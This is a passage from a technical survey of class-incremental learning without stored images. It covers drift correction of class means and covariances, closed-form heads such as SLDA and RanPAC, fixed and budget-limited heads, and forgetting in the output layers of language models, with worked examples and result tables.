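The ImageNet-100 columns need caution. On ten tasks, the three older methods scored 7 to 10 points lower here than in the previous table. At its published accuracy of 51.4%, the learned map would be level with AdaGauss. Differences in training recipe therefore change accuracy by as much as most of the differences between methods. The gain of BiCyc over AdaGauss is more reliable, because Xu and Krawczyk built BiCyc on AdaGauss's code. That gain shrank when the body started from pretrained weights, and on 200 bird species in twenty tasks BiCyc scored below AdaGauss, at 43.7% against 45.0%. Xu and Krawczyk explain that a pretrained body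 usually trains with a very low learning rate and so drifts little.

### What new data can't reveal

All these methods fit the drift in the region of feature space where the new images lie, then apply it in the region where the old classes lie. Suppose the two foxes are instead at $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, on one line through the origin. The quarter turn takes them to $(-1, 1)$ and $(-2, 2)$. The map $T$ above fits both foxes perfectly, but so do other matrices, including a reflection that flips the sign of the first feature and the smallest of all the matrices that fit.

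| Map | Error on foxes | Cat mean goes to | Dog mean goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | 0 | (0, 2), correct | (−2, 0), correct |
| Mirror image | 0 | (−2, 0), where dogs are | (0, 2), where cats are |
| Smallest matrix | 0 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The mirror image swaps the two old classes, and the smallest matrix merges them. Nothing in the new data favours the correct map. The round-trip loss in BiCyc can't identify it either, because flipping a sign twice returns every fox to exactly where it started.

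Real learners face a version of this problem. A map between two sets of 512 features has 262,144 weights. A task with 5,000 images supplies enough equations to determine them only if the image features vary in every direction. If the features of ten new classes collapse towards their class means, they lie close to a subspace of at most ten dimensions, and the data barely constrain the map along the other 502. AdaGauss includes a loss that keeps the features spread over all directions. The loss is meant to keep the covariance matrices usable, but it should also help determine the map.

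The features of new images may also drift differently from those of old images because the body is training on the new ones. Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between corrected and true means to such biases in the current data.

More varied images would help, and they need no labels. In *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, Rao, Ha and colleagues (2026) keep a fixed set of 1,024 unlabelled ImageNet photographs as anchors and add the current task's images to them. Their method, HopDC, treats the anchors as an associative memory, which looks up stored values by similarity. It draws random points from each old class's distribution, finds the 400 anchors most similar to each point, and moves the point by their average drift, giving more weight to the most similar anchors. It then recomputes the class's mean and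 covariance from the moved points. This is again a weighted shift, but the fixed photographs do not depend on the new classes, and each point gets its own shift.

Rao and colleagues prove a bound on its error. Let $\delta(z)$ be the true drift at $z$, and suppose the drift at two points differs by at most $L$ times the distance between them. If anchor $i$ lies at $k_i$ and has weight $p_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, then

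$$\Big\| \sum_i p_i \, \delta(k_i) - \delta(z) \Big\| \le \sum_i p_i \, \|\delta(k_i) - \delta(z)\| \le L \sum_i p_i \, \|k_i - z\|$$

The first step uses the triangle inequality, and the second applies the assumption. The bound grows with the average distance to the anchors, which explains why distant new data estimate the drift poorly. The bound holds for any such weighted shift, so we can test it on the first rotation example. In that example, $L = \sqrt{2}$ and the weighted average distance from the cat mean to the foxes is 1.16, which gives a bound of 1.64. The shift's actual error was 1.51.

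Rao and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on four data sets, each split into ten tasks. The table gives average final accuracy with outdated class statistics and with HopDC, for one body pretrained with labels and one pretrained without them.

| Training on new tasks | With labels: outdated | With labels: HopDC | Without labels: outdated | Without labels: HopDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
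| All weights, plain | 66.6% | 78.8% | 62.6% | 78.5% |
| All weights, distillation | 80.9% | 85.2% | 71.8% | 81.2% |
| Small add-on weights, plain | 76.5% | 83.4% | 63.0% | 78.1% |
| Small add-on weights, distillation | 84.7% | 84.8% | 74.8% | 81.3% |

The correction gained up to 16 points where the body changed freely. It gained nothing for the body pretrained with labels when only small add-on weights were trained and distillation limited their change, presumably because little drift remained. With the same training method, the other body still had 6 points to recover, so restrained training doesn't always make a correction unnecessary.

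They also compared HopDC with a learned linear map on a harder sequence of 14 tasks and 1,001 classes from seven data sets. After plain fine-tuning of the body pretrained with labels, accuracy was 75.4% with outdated statistics, 74.8% with the linear map and 78.3% with HopDC. A learned map can therefore slightly reduce accuracy when the new task covers one narrow domain and the old classes come from others. HopDC's accuracy hardly changed when they cut the anchors to 256. However, HopDC needs suitable extra images as anchors, and photographs from ImageNet may be poor anchors for X-rays, for example.

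### Errors that add up

The learner corrects every old mean after every task, and each correction starts from the previous estimate, so errors accumulate. For a class from the first of ten tasks, the final mean includes the errors of nine estimated shifts. If each shift is off by 0.2 in an unrelated direction, the final mean is off by about $0.2 \times \sqrt{9} = 0.6$, or by 1.8 if all nine errors point in the same direction. A misplaced mean also makes the next estimate worse, because the weighted shift averages over the wrong neighbours and the altered images are moved toward the wrong target.

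This can do a lot of harm over long task sequences. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Xu and Krawczyk, 2026) divides the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet into 10, 20 or 40 tasks and trains from scratch.

| Method | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted shift | 29.5% | 26.3% | 10.9% |
| Altered images | 30.2% | 18.1% | 13.6% |
| Learned map | 34.2% | 24.9% | 15.3% |
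| Their own method | 35.8% | 31.8% | 23.2% |

Along a row, the amount of data per task changes as well as the number of corrections. With 40 tasks, each task brings only five classes and 2,500 images, so each correction uses less varied data, and the body probably learns worse features. Xu and Krawczyk's own method still updates the stored statistics after each task, but it also trains the head on synthetic points that lie between each old class and the nearest new features. It held up better but still lost a third of its accuracy.

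A learner can partly check a correction before applying it to the old classes. With ten new classes, for example, it could fit the map on eight, use it to move the other two classes' means from the old body to the new one, and compare the results with their true means in the new body. A large error would suggest that the map will also misplace the old classes' means. A small error would be weaker evidence that the map works for them, because the body was updated on data from the two held-out classes but not from the old ones.

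### Storage and running time

How much storage the learner saves depends on whether it keeps means or covariances. The figures in the table are for 100 classes and 512 features, at one byte per colour value of an image and four bytes per stored number.

| What the learner stores | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 CIFAR images | 2,000 × 32 × 32 × 3 bytes | 6.1 MB |
| 100 class means | 100 × 512 × 4 bytes | 0.2 MB |
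| One shared covariance matrix | 512 × 512 × 4 bytes | 1.05 MB |
| 100 covariance matrices | 100 × 1.05 MB | about 105 MB |

A full set of covariance matrices takes 17 times as much space as the images it replaces. Storing only half of each symmetric matrix would still take about 53 MB. AdaGauss and BiCyc reduce the features to 64 dimensions, which brings 100 matrices down to 1.6 MB. With larger photographs, the images take more space than the full matrices. At 224 by 224 pixels, 2,000 uncompressed images take about 300 MB. These sizes hardly matter where the law forbids keeping images.

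Every method here also needs a copy of the old body, about 45 MB for a ResNet-18, while the new task trains. Learners that use distillation keep this copy anyway. The methods need a clear end to each task, so that there are two versions of the body to compare.

The extra computation is small. Xu and Krawczyk timed training on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks with 100 epochs each. Plain distillation took about 200 seconds per task. The weighted shift added about 5% and the altered images about 3%. The learned map brought the total above 260 seconds because they trained it for 30 additional epochs. A linear map doesn't need those epochs. After one pass of the new images through each version of the body, ordinary least squares can compute the best matrix directly from the feature vectors.

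## Limiting drift with pretrained bodies and fixed heads

The corrections in the previous section estimate the drift caused by training the body. A learner can also prevent much of this drift by freezing a pretrained body and updating only the head, by training the body slowly and refitting the head from stored class statistics, or by fixing the head in advance and training the body to match it. The choice matters most when the new data are unlike the pretraining data.

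### Heads built from running sums

A frozen body gives an image the same features whenever it arrives, so the learner can build the head from sums over the training images, without gradient descent.

Streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA), which Hayes and Kanan applied to deep networks in 2020, keeps a count $c_k$ and a mean $\mu_k$ for each class, and one matrix $S$ that totals the variation around the class means. When an image of class $k$ arrives with features $z$, the learner computes

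$$S \leftarrow S + \frac{c_k}{c_k + 1} (z - \mu_k)(z - \mu_k)^\top, \qquad \mu_k \leftarrow \frac{c_k \mu_k + z}{c_k + 1}, \qquad c_k \leftarrow c_k + 1$$

After $N$ images the shared covariance is $\Sigma = S/N$, and the head follows directly:

$$\Lambda = [(1 - \varepsilon)\Sigma + \varepsilon I]^{-1}, \qquad w_k = \Lambda \mu_k, \qquad b_k = -\tfrac{1}{2} \mu_k^\top \Lambda \mu_k$$

This is the linear discriminant rule from the section on small memories, written as rows and biases. The constant $\varepsilon$, usually 0.0001, makes the matrix invertible.

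$S$ always equals $\sum_i z_i z_i^\top - \sum_k c_k \mu_k \mu_k^\top$, which doesn't depend on the order of the data, so the learner gets the same head whether the classes arrive one at a time or mixed together. Gradient descent lacks this property, as the fox example showed. The version that Lesort and colleagues tested replaces $c_k$ in the fraction with the total number of images seen, so its result depends slightly on the order. If each mean starts at the class's first image, this replacement overstates the variance by only about 1% with 500 images per class.

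RanPAC, a 2023 method by McDonnell and colleagues, adds a layer of random features between the body and the head. It multiplies $z$ by a random matrix $R$ that never changes and sets negative results to zero, which gives $h = \max(0, Rz)$. It then fits the head by ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_i \|W h_i - y_i\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

where $y_i$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. Setting the derivative to zero gives $W(G + \lambda I) = C$, and so

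$$W = C (G + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad G = \sum_i h_i h_i^\top, \qquad C = \sum_i y_i h_i^\top$$

Both $G$ and $C$ are sums, so the order of the data again makes no difference. The learner can also change $\lambda$ later without revisiting old images.

With the random layer, a linear head can separate classes that no linear head on the original features could. In an earlier example, dogs formed two groups at $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and cats lay between them at $(1, 1)$. Suppose two rows of $R$ are $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The first group of dogs then has the new features $(2, 0)$, the second has $(0, 2)$, and cats have $(0, 0)$. The two new features add up to 2 for every dog and 0 for every cat, so a linear head can tell them apart. In practice the rows are random, so the method needs many of them. With 10,000 random features, $G$ takes 400 MB at four bytes per number.

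### Which head works best on frozen features

Lesort and colleagues compared trained heads with three that need no gradient descent: nearest neighbours, nearest class means and SLDA. All three did well whether tasks added new classes or new examples of known classes, and SLDA did best of the three. Among the trained heads, a cosine head that updated only the true class's row did best when tasks added new classes.

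They also fitted each head to random subsets of the training images, in shuffled order. The table shows accuracy with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet on Core50, a set of 50 objects filmed in different surroundings.

| Head | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained | 32.8% | 61.8% | 69.0% | 76.3% |
| Nearest class mean | 28.8% | 56.5% | 63.2% | 71.5% |
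| SLDA | 17.3% | 17.7% | 60.1% | 78.6% |

The shuffled order favours the trained head, which would lose accuracy if the classes arrived in sequence. The other two heads would score the same or nearly the same.

SLDA did badly on small subsets, probably because of its covariance matrix. With 500 images from 50 classes, there are at most 450 independent deviations from the class means, but the features have 512 dimensions. The estimated variance is zero in the directions these deviations don't span, so with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ the matrix $\Lambda$ multiplies any difference in those directions by 10,000. A learner with few images should blend much more of the identity matrix into the covariance estimate or use plain class means.

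### Random features against learned ones

Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues asked in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* whether continual training produces useful features at all. Their method, RanDumb, has no trained body. It turns the raw pixels into 25,000 random features, which are cosines and sines of random combinations of the pixels, and classifies with class means and a shared covariance. It stores no images. The table gives final accuracy when the classes arrive one at a time and every method sees each image once.

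| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MiniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, 500 stored images | 40.6% | 12.5% | 5.7% |
| PEC, the best earlier method | 58.9% | 26.5% | 14.9% |
| RanDumb | 55.6% | 28.6% | 17.7% |
| Network trained on all classes together | 74.2% | 33.0% | 25.3% |

The comparison gives little evidence about learners that can make many passes over each task, because a single pass is too short to train a good body from scratch. Even joint training reached only 33.0% on CIFAR-100. With many passes, a ResNet-18 with distillation and transported class means reached about 45% in ten tasks without stored images.

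In a second experiment, they replaced the random features with those of a frozen vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes. They compared this with SLCA, a 2023 method by Zhang and colleagues that keeps training the body at a low learning rate. Each task after the first added one class. The linear head on the frozen features beat most of the fine-tuning and prompt-tuning methods they tested.

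That advantage depends heavily on the tasks being so small. The third row adds SLCA's accuracy on the same four data sets split into ten equal tasks, as listed by Rao and colleagues. The frozen body's score would be the same with either split.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | Bird species | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen body, linear head | 86.8% | 64.9% | 88.5% | 67.1% |
| SLCA, one class per task | 86.8% | 54.2% | 82.1% | 18.2% |
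| SLCA, ten equal tasks | 91.5% | 77.0% | 84.7% | 67.7% |
| Joint training | 93.8% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 86.9% |

With ten tasks, SLCA beats the frozen body by 12 points on ImageNet-R and 5 on CIFAR-100, ties it on cars and loses by 4 on birds. These results come from two groups that used different code, so differences of a point or two mean little. Tasks with one class are probably hard for fine-tuning because a softmax over a single class always gives a probability of 1, so a method that compares only the current task's classes gets no gradient.

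A frozen body also can't supply features that it didn't learn in pretraining. When Lesort and colleagues froze a body pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fitted heads for CIFAR-100, the heads reached between 13% and 26% accuracy, depending on the type of head, with the best learning rate or a closed-form fit. With a body pretrained on CIFAR-100, the same heads reached 61% to 64%. The images in the two sets look alike, but training a body on only ten classes does little to preserve the details that distinguish a hundred.

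### Refitting on synthetic features

A learner that needs better features has to train the body, and then the old rows of the head go out of date. SLCA refits them after every task without any stored images:

1. Train the body on the new task with a lower learning rate than the head.
2. Pass the new images through the body, and store the mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ of each new class.
3. Draw the same number of synthetic feature vectors from each class's Gaussian distribution, old and new. A vector is $\mu_k + A_k u$, where $A_k A_k^\top = \Sigma_k$ and $u$ contains independent standard normal numbers.
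4. Freeze the body and retrain the whole head on these vectors.

With $s$ vectors per class and $K$ classes, step 4 minimises the ordinary cross-entropy

$$-\frac{1}{sK} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i=1}^{s} \log \frac{e^{o_k(z_{k,i})}}{\sum_j e^{o_j(z_{k,i})}}$$

where $z_{k,i}$ is the $i$-th vector for class $k$. The equal number of vectors removes the recency bias. Each Gaussian also summarises every image of its class, whereas a refit on stored examples would have perhaps 20.

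*LCA* applies this to a body that changes by merging. It trains small add-on weights on each task. For each weight, it keeps the change from the starting value that is larger in absolute value, whether from the current task or the earlier merges. If a weight moved by 0.3 in the first task and by −0.5 in the second, the merged model uses −0.5. The merged body differs from the one each old head was trained with, so the heads need refitting.

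Its loss for class $k$, called Local Classifier Alignment, adds a penalty to the cross-entropy $\ell$:

$$L_k = \mathbb{E}[\ell(z)] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\big[|\ell(z) - \ell(z')|\big]$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are two synthetic vectors of the same class. If their losses are 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 and the difference is 0.8, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the total is 0.58. If both losses were 0.5, the total would be 0.5. The penalty favours heads with similar losses across a class, and it reduces the influence of synthetic vectors that fall among those of another class.

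The table gives the merged model's accuracy with and without the refit, averaged over all stages of training. The model starts from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet with 1,000 classes.

| Data set | No refit | Refit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTAB, five very different kinds of image | 84.6% | 95.2% | 10.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 66.5% | 75.0% | 8.5 |
| Car models | 70.1% | 76.2% | 6.1 |
| Bird species | 86.7% | 90.8% | 4.1 |
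| CIFAR-100 | 92.8% | 94.8% | 2.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 84.3% | 85.8% | 1.5 |
| OmniBenchmark | 81.1% | 81.4% | 0.3 |
| Average | 80.9% | 85.6% | 4.7 |

The experiment is better evidence for refitting than for the penalty. Replacing SLCA's own refit with the new loss gave 89.0% accuracy on birds, compared with 90.0% for the original SLCA, although the new loss had not been tuned for that test.

The refit doesn't need gradient descent either. Rao and colleagues compute a classifier directly from the stored Gaussians, after blending each class's covariance with the average of all the covariances and with the identity matrix:

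$$\Sigma_k' = 0.2 \, \Sigma_k + 2.0 \, \bar\Sigma + 0.5 \, I$$

The blend helps because one class rarely has enough images to show variation in all 768 of a transformer's feature directions. On the sequence of 1,001 classes from seven data sets, with small add-on weights, distillation and corrected Gaussians, the blended classifier reached 82.6% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for refitting by gradient descent and 78.6% for linear discriminant analysis with one shared covariance. The blended classifier keeps only the 64 main directions of each class's own covariance, which makes prediction nearly as fast as with a linear head.

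### When stored Gaussians go out of date

The synthetic features describe each old class as an earlier body represented it. If the features have since rotated by a quarter turn, as in the earlier examples, a head refit on the outdated Gaussians could classify every synthetic cat correctly but no real one. A low refitting loss therefore doesn't show that the head works on real data.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning*, move each old class mean by the weighted shift of nearby new images, as the previous section described. They don't update the old covariances, but try to stop the body from changing the shape of a class while it trains.

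For each new class they compute a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ with the old body before training begins. The distance between two images is then

$$d(z_i, z_j) = \sqrt{(z_i - z_j)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z_i - z_j)}$$

and the loss is the absolute difference between this distance in the new body and in the old one, summed over pairs of images. Suppose foxes have a variance of 1 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second, and the features of two foxes differ by $(1, 0.5)$. Their distance is $\sqrt{1 + 1} = 1.41$. If training stretches the difference to $(2, 0.5)$, the distance becomes 2.24 and the loss is 0.82. A quarter turn changes the difference to $(-0.5, 1)$ and the distance to 2.06, so the loss also penalises rotation. Moving all foxes by the same amount costs nothing, which is why the means need a separate correction. The loss uses only new images, so it protects old classes only as far as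 their features change in similar ways.

Wu and colleagues tested the parts on ImageNet-R in ten tasks.

| Version | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add-on weights only | 79.4% |
| With corrected means and a refit | 80.8% |
| With the covariance loss and a refit | 80.7% |
| With both and a refit | 81.6% |
| With both, a refit and distillation of image-patch features | 81.9% |

The first row has no refit, so the gains combine the effects of refitting and of correcting the Gaussians. Rao and colleagues' comparison of outdated and corrected statistics, in the previous section, isolates the effect of the correction.

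### Heads fixed in advance

The learner can also choose all the rows of the head before training and never change them. The usual choice is the arrangement that neural collapse produces, with rows of equal length and equal angles between them. For $K$ classes, let $e_k$ be a list of $K$ numbers with a 1 in position $k$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $\mathbf{1}$ contain only ones. The rows are

$$w_k = \sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}} \Big( e_k - \frac{1}{K} \mathbf{1} \Big)$$

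Each row has length 1, and rotating all the rows together into the feature space preserves their lengths and the angles between them. For cats, dogs and foxes, the rows could be $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Training then pulls each image's features towards the row of its class, for instance by minimising one minus the cosine between them.

A fixed head can't develop unequal rows, so it prevents the growth of the fox row that caused most of the harm in the fox example. The fox row is also in place before training on foxes begins, so the model can learn to keep cat and dog features away from it.

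A fixed head does not stop the body from drifting. If the learner trains only on foxes, it can bring the loss to zero by sending every image to the fox row, $(-0.5, -0.87)$, and it will then classify every cat as a fox. A cat is classified correctly only until its features have turned 60° towards the fox row. With 100 classes the rows are 90.6° apart, so the limit is about 45°. LUCIR, which freezes each row once its class is old, needed an extra loss to hold the old features in place. I think a fully fixed head would also need such a loss, or replay, in any long sequence of tasks.

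This also requires guessing the number of classes in advance. If the rows are equally spaced for 100 classes, a 101st cannot be added at the same spacing, and a 512-dimensional feature space can hold at most 513 such rows.

Equal spacing causes a further problem with a pretrained body. Such a body usually places cats closer to dogs than to trucks, but the fixed head requires equal angles between all three. The body therefore has to change more than it would for a head fitted to its features, and it has to change most when the new images are unfamiliar. Freezing the body doesn't work, since its features generally won't align with head rows chosen in advance. A trainable layer between the two could rotate the features to match, but that layer can itself forget.

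### Limiting how far the weights can move

Class means give the head rows that depend only on the body. So do the text descriptions in CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network to give matching features to a picture and its caption. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of sentences that name each class. *STABLE* analyses heads like these, whose scores come directly from the features.

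The margin of an image is the score of its true class minus the highest score among the other classes, and the prediction is correct while the margin is positive. Let $\theta^*$ be the trainable weights at the end of a task and $\theta$ the weights later. Assume that no score changes by more than $C$ times the distance $\|\theta - \theta^*\|$ near $\theta^*$. The true class's score can then fall by at most that amount and a rival's can rise by the same amount, so

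$$\text{loss of margin} \le 2C \, \|\theta - \theta^*\|$$

If an image has a margin of 0.3 and $C$ is 0.5, its prediction can't switch from one old class to another until the weights have moved by 0.3. The margin covers only the classes seen so far, so the prediction can still switch to a new class. The bound also resets at each task, so small losses can add up over a long sequence.

The optimiser sets a budget $\tau$ for the distance and adds a pull back towards $\theta^*$. Its strength $\lambda$ changes after every step:

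- If the distance is more than 5% above the budget, $\lambda$ grows in proportion to the excess of the squared distance, plus the average excess of earlier steps in the task.
- If it is more than 5% below, $\lambda$ shrinks by a factor that depends on how far below it is.
- Otherwise $\lambda$ stays the same.

With a budget of 1 and a distance of 0.5, for example, $\lambda$ falls by about 4% per step. The pull is therefore strong just after a task switch, when the weights move fastest and the stability gap appears, and weaker once the weights have returned. The learner sets the budget from the first task and keeps it for the whole sequence.

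The experiments trained small add-on weights in a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and classified images using class means and a shared covariance. On ImageNet-R, split into 100 tasks of two classes, final accuracy was 0.66% with Adam, a standard optimiser, and 73.1% with STABLE. Training on all classes together reached 79.9%. Clearing Adam's internal averages at each task switch raised its accuracy only to 0.77%, so outdated averages were not the main cause of the low accuracy. A constant-strength pull also did worse than STABLE, even after tuning.

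Adam collapsed only with unprotected add-on weights on very long sequences. Learned prompts, which change the body less, reached 68.0% with Adam and 73.0% with STABLE on the same 100 tasks. With CLIP and ten tasks, add-on weights reached 64.3% with Adam and 81.3% with STABLE.

Training on a sequence of tasks can also reduce CLIP's accuracy on classes outside the sequence. Before training on the ten ImageNet-R tasks, CLIP recognised 88.4% of the images in Food101, a set of food photographs, from the class names alone. Afterwards, it recognised 74.8% with Adam and 88.6% with STABLE. All the experiments used pretrained bodies that stayed frozen apart from the add-on weights or prompts, so it is unclear whether a budget would work as well for a body trained from scratch, which has to change much more.

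### Accuracy in 2026, and unfamiliar data

Frozen features come close to joint training on some data sets but do much worse on others. Rao and colleagues compared three approaches over ten tasks, each with the same transformer, pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21K, and the same kind of Gaussian classifier.

| Approach | CIFAR-100 | Bird species | ImageNet-R | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen body with random features | 91.3% | 85.7% | 75.9% | 66.7% |
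| Trained body with distillation, outdated Gaussians | 89.5% | 84.2% | 78.4% | 71.4% |
| Trained body with distillation, corrected Gaussians | 90.9% | 87.2% | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Joint training | 93.6% | 88.4% | 83.4% | 86.8% |

On CIFAR-100, the frozen body scores 2 points below joint training, and training it further does not help. On cars, it scores 20 points below, and training the body and correcting the statistics closes most of the gap. Pretraining on a large, general set of images does little to teach a body the small differences between car models. ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes, falls in between.

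Pretraining quality also matters, as it did for last-layer training on Google Landmarks. With a body pretrained without labels, the frozen approach averaged 71.9% over the four data sets, while add-on weights with distillation and corrected Gaussians reached 81.3%, and joint training reached 82.2%.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Guided Dynamic Sparsification for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning*, ran a wider comparison on one pretrained transformer. Their method, SGDS, trains separate add-on weights for each task and switches off part of the signal entering them, so that dissimilar classes use different units. The table shows final accuracy without stored images, with CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks and the other datasets into ten. ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

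| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.2% | 22.8% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Class means on the frozen body | 81.3% | 54.6% | 48.9% | 53.6% |
| SLCA | 88.6% | 77.0% | 58.7% | 61.3% |
| RanPAC | 90.6% | 77.9% | 61.8% | 62.0% |
| SGDS | 91.6% | 80.5% | 66.6% | 66.5% |

RanPAC is a point behind SGDS on CIFAR-100 but 3 to 5 points behind on the other three datasets. It trains add-on weights in its otherwise frozen body, but only during the first task. This works well if later tasks resemble the first. Wu and colleagues also found that RanPAC does well on CIFAR-100 and bird images, which they attribute to those images' similarity to ImageNet.

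Small differences between methods in such tables are unreliable. Liu and colleagues measured 77.9% for RanPAC on ImageNet-R, while Rao and colleagues list 72.5%. This 5.4-point gap is larger than the 3.5-point gap between SLCA and SGDS on the same data.

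## Output layers in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its head has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 2,048 features, so its head holds about 263 million weights, a fifth of the model's total. A token's logit is still the dot product of its row and the current feature vector.

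A language model's output head is harder to replace than an image classifier's, partly because its rows correspond to tokens rather than classes. A model that labels the relation between two names by writing "city of death" or "city of residence" uses the rows for "city" and "of" in both answers, and in all its other text. Many models also use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors, which is called weight tying. Kim and Choi (2026) trained six Llama and Qwen models in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*. The four smaller ones use weight tying, and the two with 8 billion weights don't.

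If a language model has separate input and output matrices, new output rows can compensate for a change in the features, such as the swapped coordinates of the cats and dogs. If the matrices are tied, the new rows also change the vector that the body receives for every input word, so the features change again. A developer who needs only classification can avoid both changes by putting an ordinary head, with one row per class, on the model's body.

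### Classifier drift on a frozen BERT

In *Teamwork Is Not Always Good*, Liu and Huang (2023) isolated the damage in the last layer by freezing BERT, a pretrained text model, and training only a linear head on a sequence of tasks, without stored examples.

They compared this baseline with three other ways of training the head. The table gives the final F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the true labels it finds. MAVEN's event types are divided into five tasks, Few-NERD's named-entity types into eight, and TACRED's relations between people, organisations and other entities into ten.

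| How the head trains on a new task | MAVEN | Few-NERD | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows, softmax over all classes so far | 22.3% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| New rows only, softmax over all classes so far | 26.8% | 17.6% | 22.7% |
| New rows only, softmax over new classes | 68.5% | 61.7% | 49.2% |
| New rows only, softmax over new classes and "other" | 75.5% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| All rows, on all tasks together | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.3% |

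Freezing the old rows barely helped while their logits stayed in the softmax. To see why, Liu and Huang tracked the logits on test examples from the first task. In the baseline, the true class's logit fell a little and then levelled off, but the highest logit among the newest classes rose with every task. Freezing the old rows made that rise steeper, probably because the new rows then had to outgrow old rows that could not change. In the fox example, too, the growth of the new row caused most of the harm.

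Computing the softmax over the new classes alone removes that competition, but it leaves the scale of each task's logits arbitrary. The "other" class fixes the scale with a constant logit of 0. Its training examples are text that belongs to none of the new classes. Suppose such an example gets a logit of −2 for each of two new classes. The softmax then gives "other" a probability of 79%. Raising both new logits by 5 would reduce that probability to 2% and sharply increase the loss. Training therefore pushes every task's logits on such examples below the same reference.

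This version also trains on extra negative examples, so its near tie with joint training on MAVEN makes it look slightly better than it is. Frozen features also limit how well even a good head can perform. When Liu and Huang trained BERT as well as the head, with 20 stored examples per class, the score on TACRED rose from 67.4% to 81.4%.

### Old classes that a new probe finds and the model doesn't

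Kim and Choi trained whole language models on TACRED, using 40 relations split into eight tasks of five. The model has to write the relation's name as text, without being told which task it comes from. With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B answered 97.5% of the first task's questions correctly after training on that task, and none of them after training on one more.

Their method limits how far each update can change old outputs. If training changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$, its output for an old input $x$ changes by $\Delta W x$. An update with no component along the directions that old inputs occupied leaves the old outputs alone. After each task, the method therefore stores the main directions $i$ of every matrix's inputs, along with the average squared size $\lambda_i$ of the inputs in each direction. During later tasks it multiplies the update along direction $i$ by

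$$\frac{f}{f + \mu \lambda_i}$$

where $f$ is a noise level and $\mu$ grows with the amount of earlier training. With $f = 1$, $\mu = 2$ and $\lambda_i = 12$, only 4% of the update remains. The method adds further protection for classes that new ones closely resemble.

To test what this protection preserves, Kim and Choi trained Llama-3.2-1B normally on four tasks, then trained it on the fifth in several ways. The table gives each version's accuracy on the first three tasks after the fifth, from a single run. The new probe uses each version's own final-layer features. The last column uses the same probe for every version, fitted on the protected model after the fifth task.

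| Training on the fifth task | Model's own answers | New probe | Protected model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 81.6% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Protection switched off | 0.0% | 81.4% | 10.6% |
| Stored directions scrambled | 1.2% | 87.5% | 27.4% |
| Unprotected direction, with steps as small as under protection | 0.0% | 85.1% | 28.7% |

The model's own accuracy fell by 80 to 82 points, while the new probe's accuracy changed by less than 5 points in either direction. The representations of the old classes had moved to where neither the model's output rows nor the protected model's probe could separate them. Small steps didn't prevent this, so the direction of the updates mattered more than their size.

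The probe scores are weaker evidence of memory. A probe on the pretrained model already reached 78.3% before the model had trained on any of the tasks. So most of the surviving separability came from pretraining, as Hess and colleagues' objection would predict. Probing is also easier, since the probe picks one of the classes seen so far, while the model has to produce every word of the label from its whole vocabulary.

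### Protecting only the body or only the head

If the last layer alone caused the problem, protecting it should be enough. Kim and Choi tested this over the whole sequence of eight tasks. In Llama-3.2-1B, the "head" here is the matrix shared between input and output, and the scaling step just before the output.

| Part protected | Final accuracy | Accuracy on each task just after learning it |
|---|---|---|
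| Whole model | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| Body only | 53.6% | 90.3% |
| Head only | 12.1% | 91.3% |

A model that answered only the last of eight tasks would score at most 12.5%, so protecting the head alone preserved almost nothing from the earlier tasks. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, which reached 35.1%. The score for protecting the body alone is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 11 points over three runs. After five tasks, however, new probes on the first four scored between 82% and 86% in all three versions.

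Kim and Choi then passed the features from each version through every version's head. The table gives accuracy on the first four tasks after training on the fifth, averaged over three runs.

| Features from | Fully protected model's head | Head from the body-only version | Head from the head-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully protected model | 80.4% | 43.4% | 80.7% |
| Body-only version | 61.8% | 23.8% | 60.9% |
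| Head-only version | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

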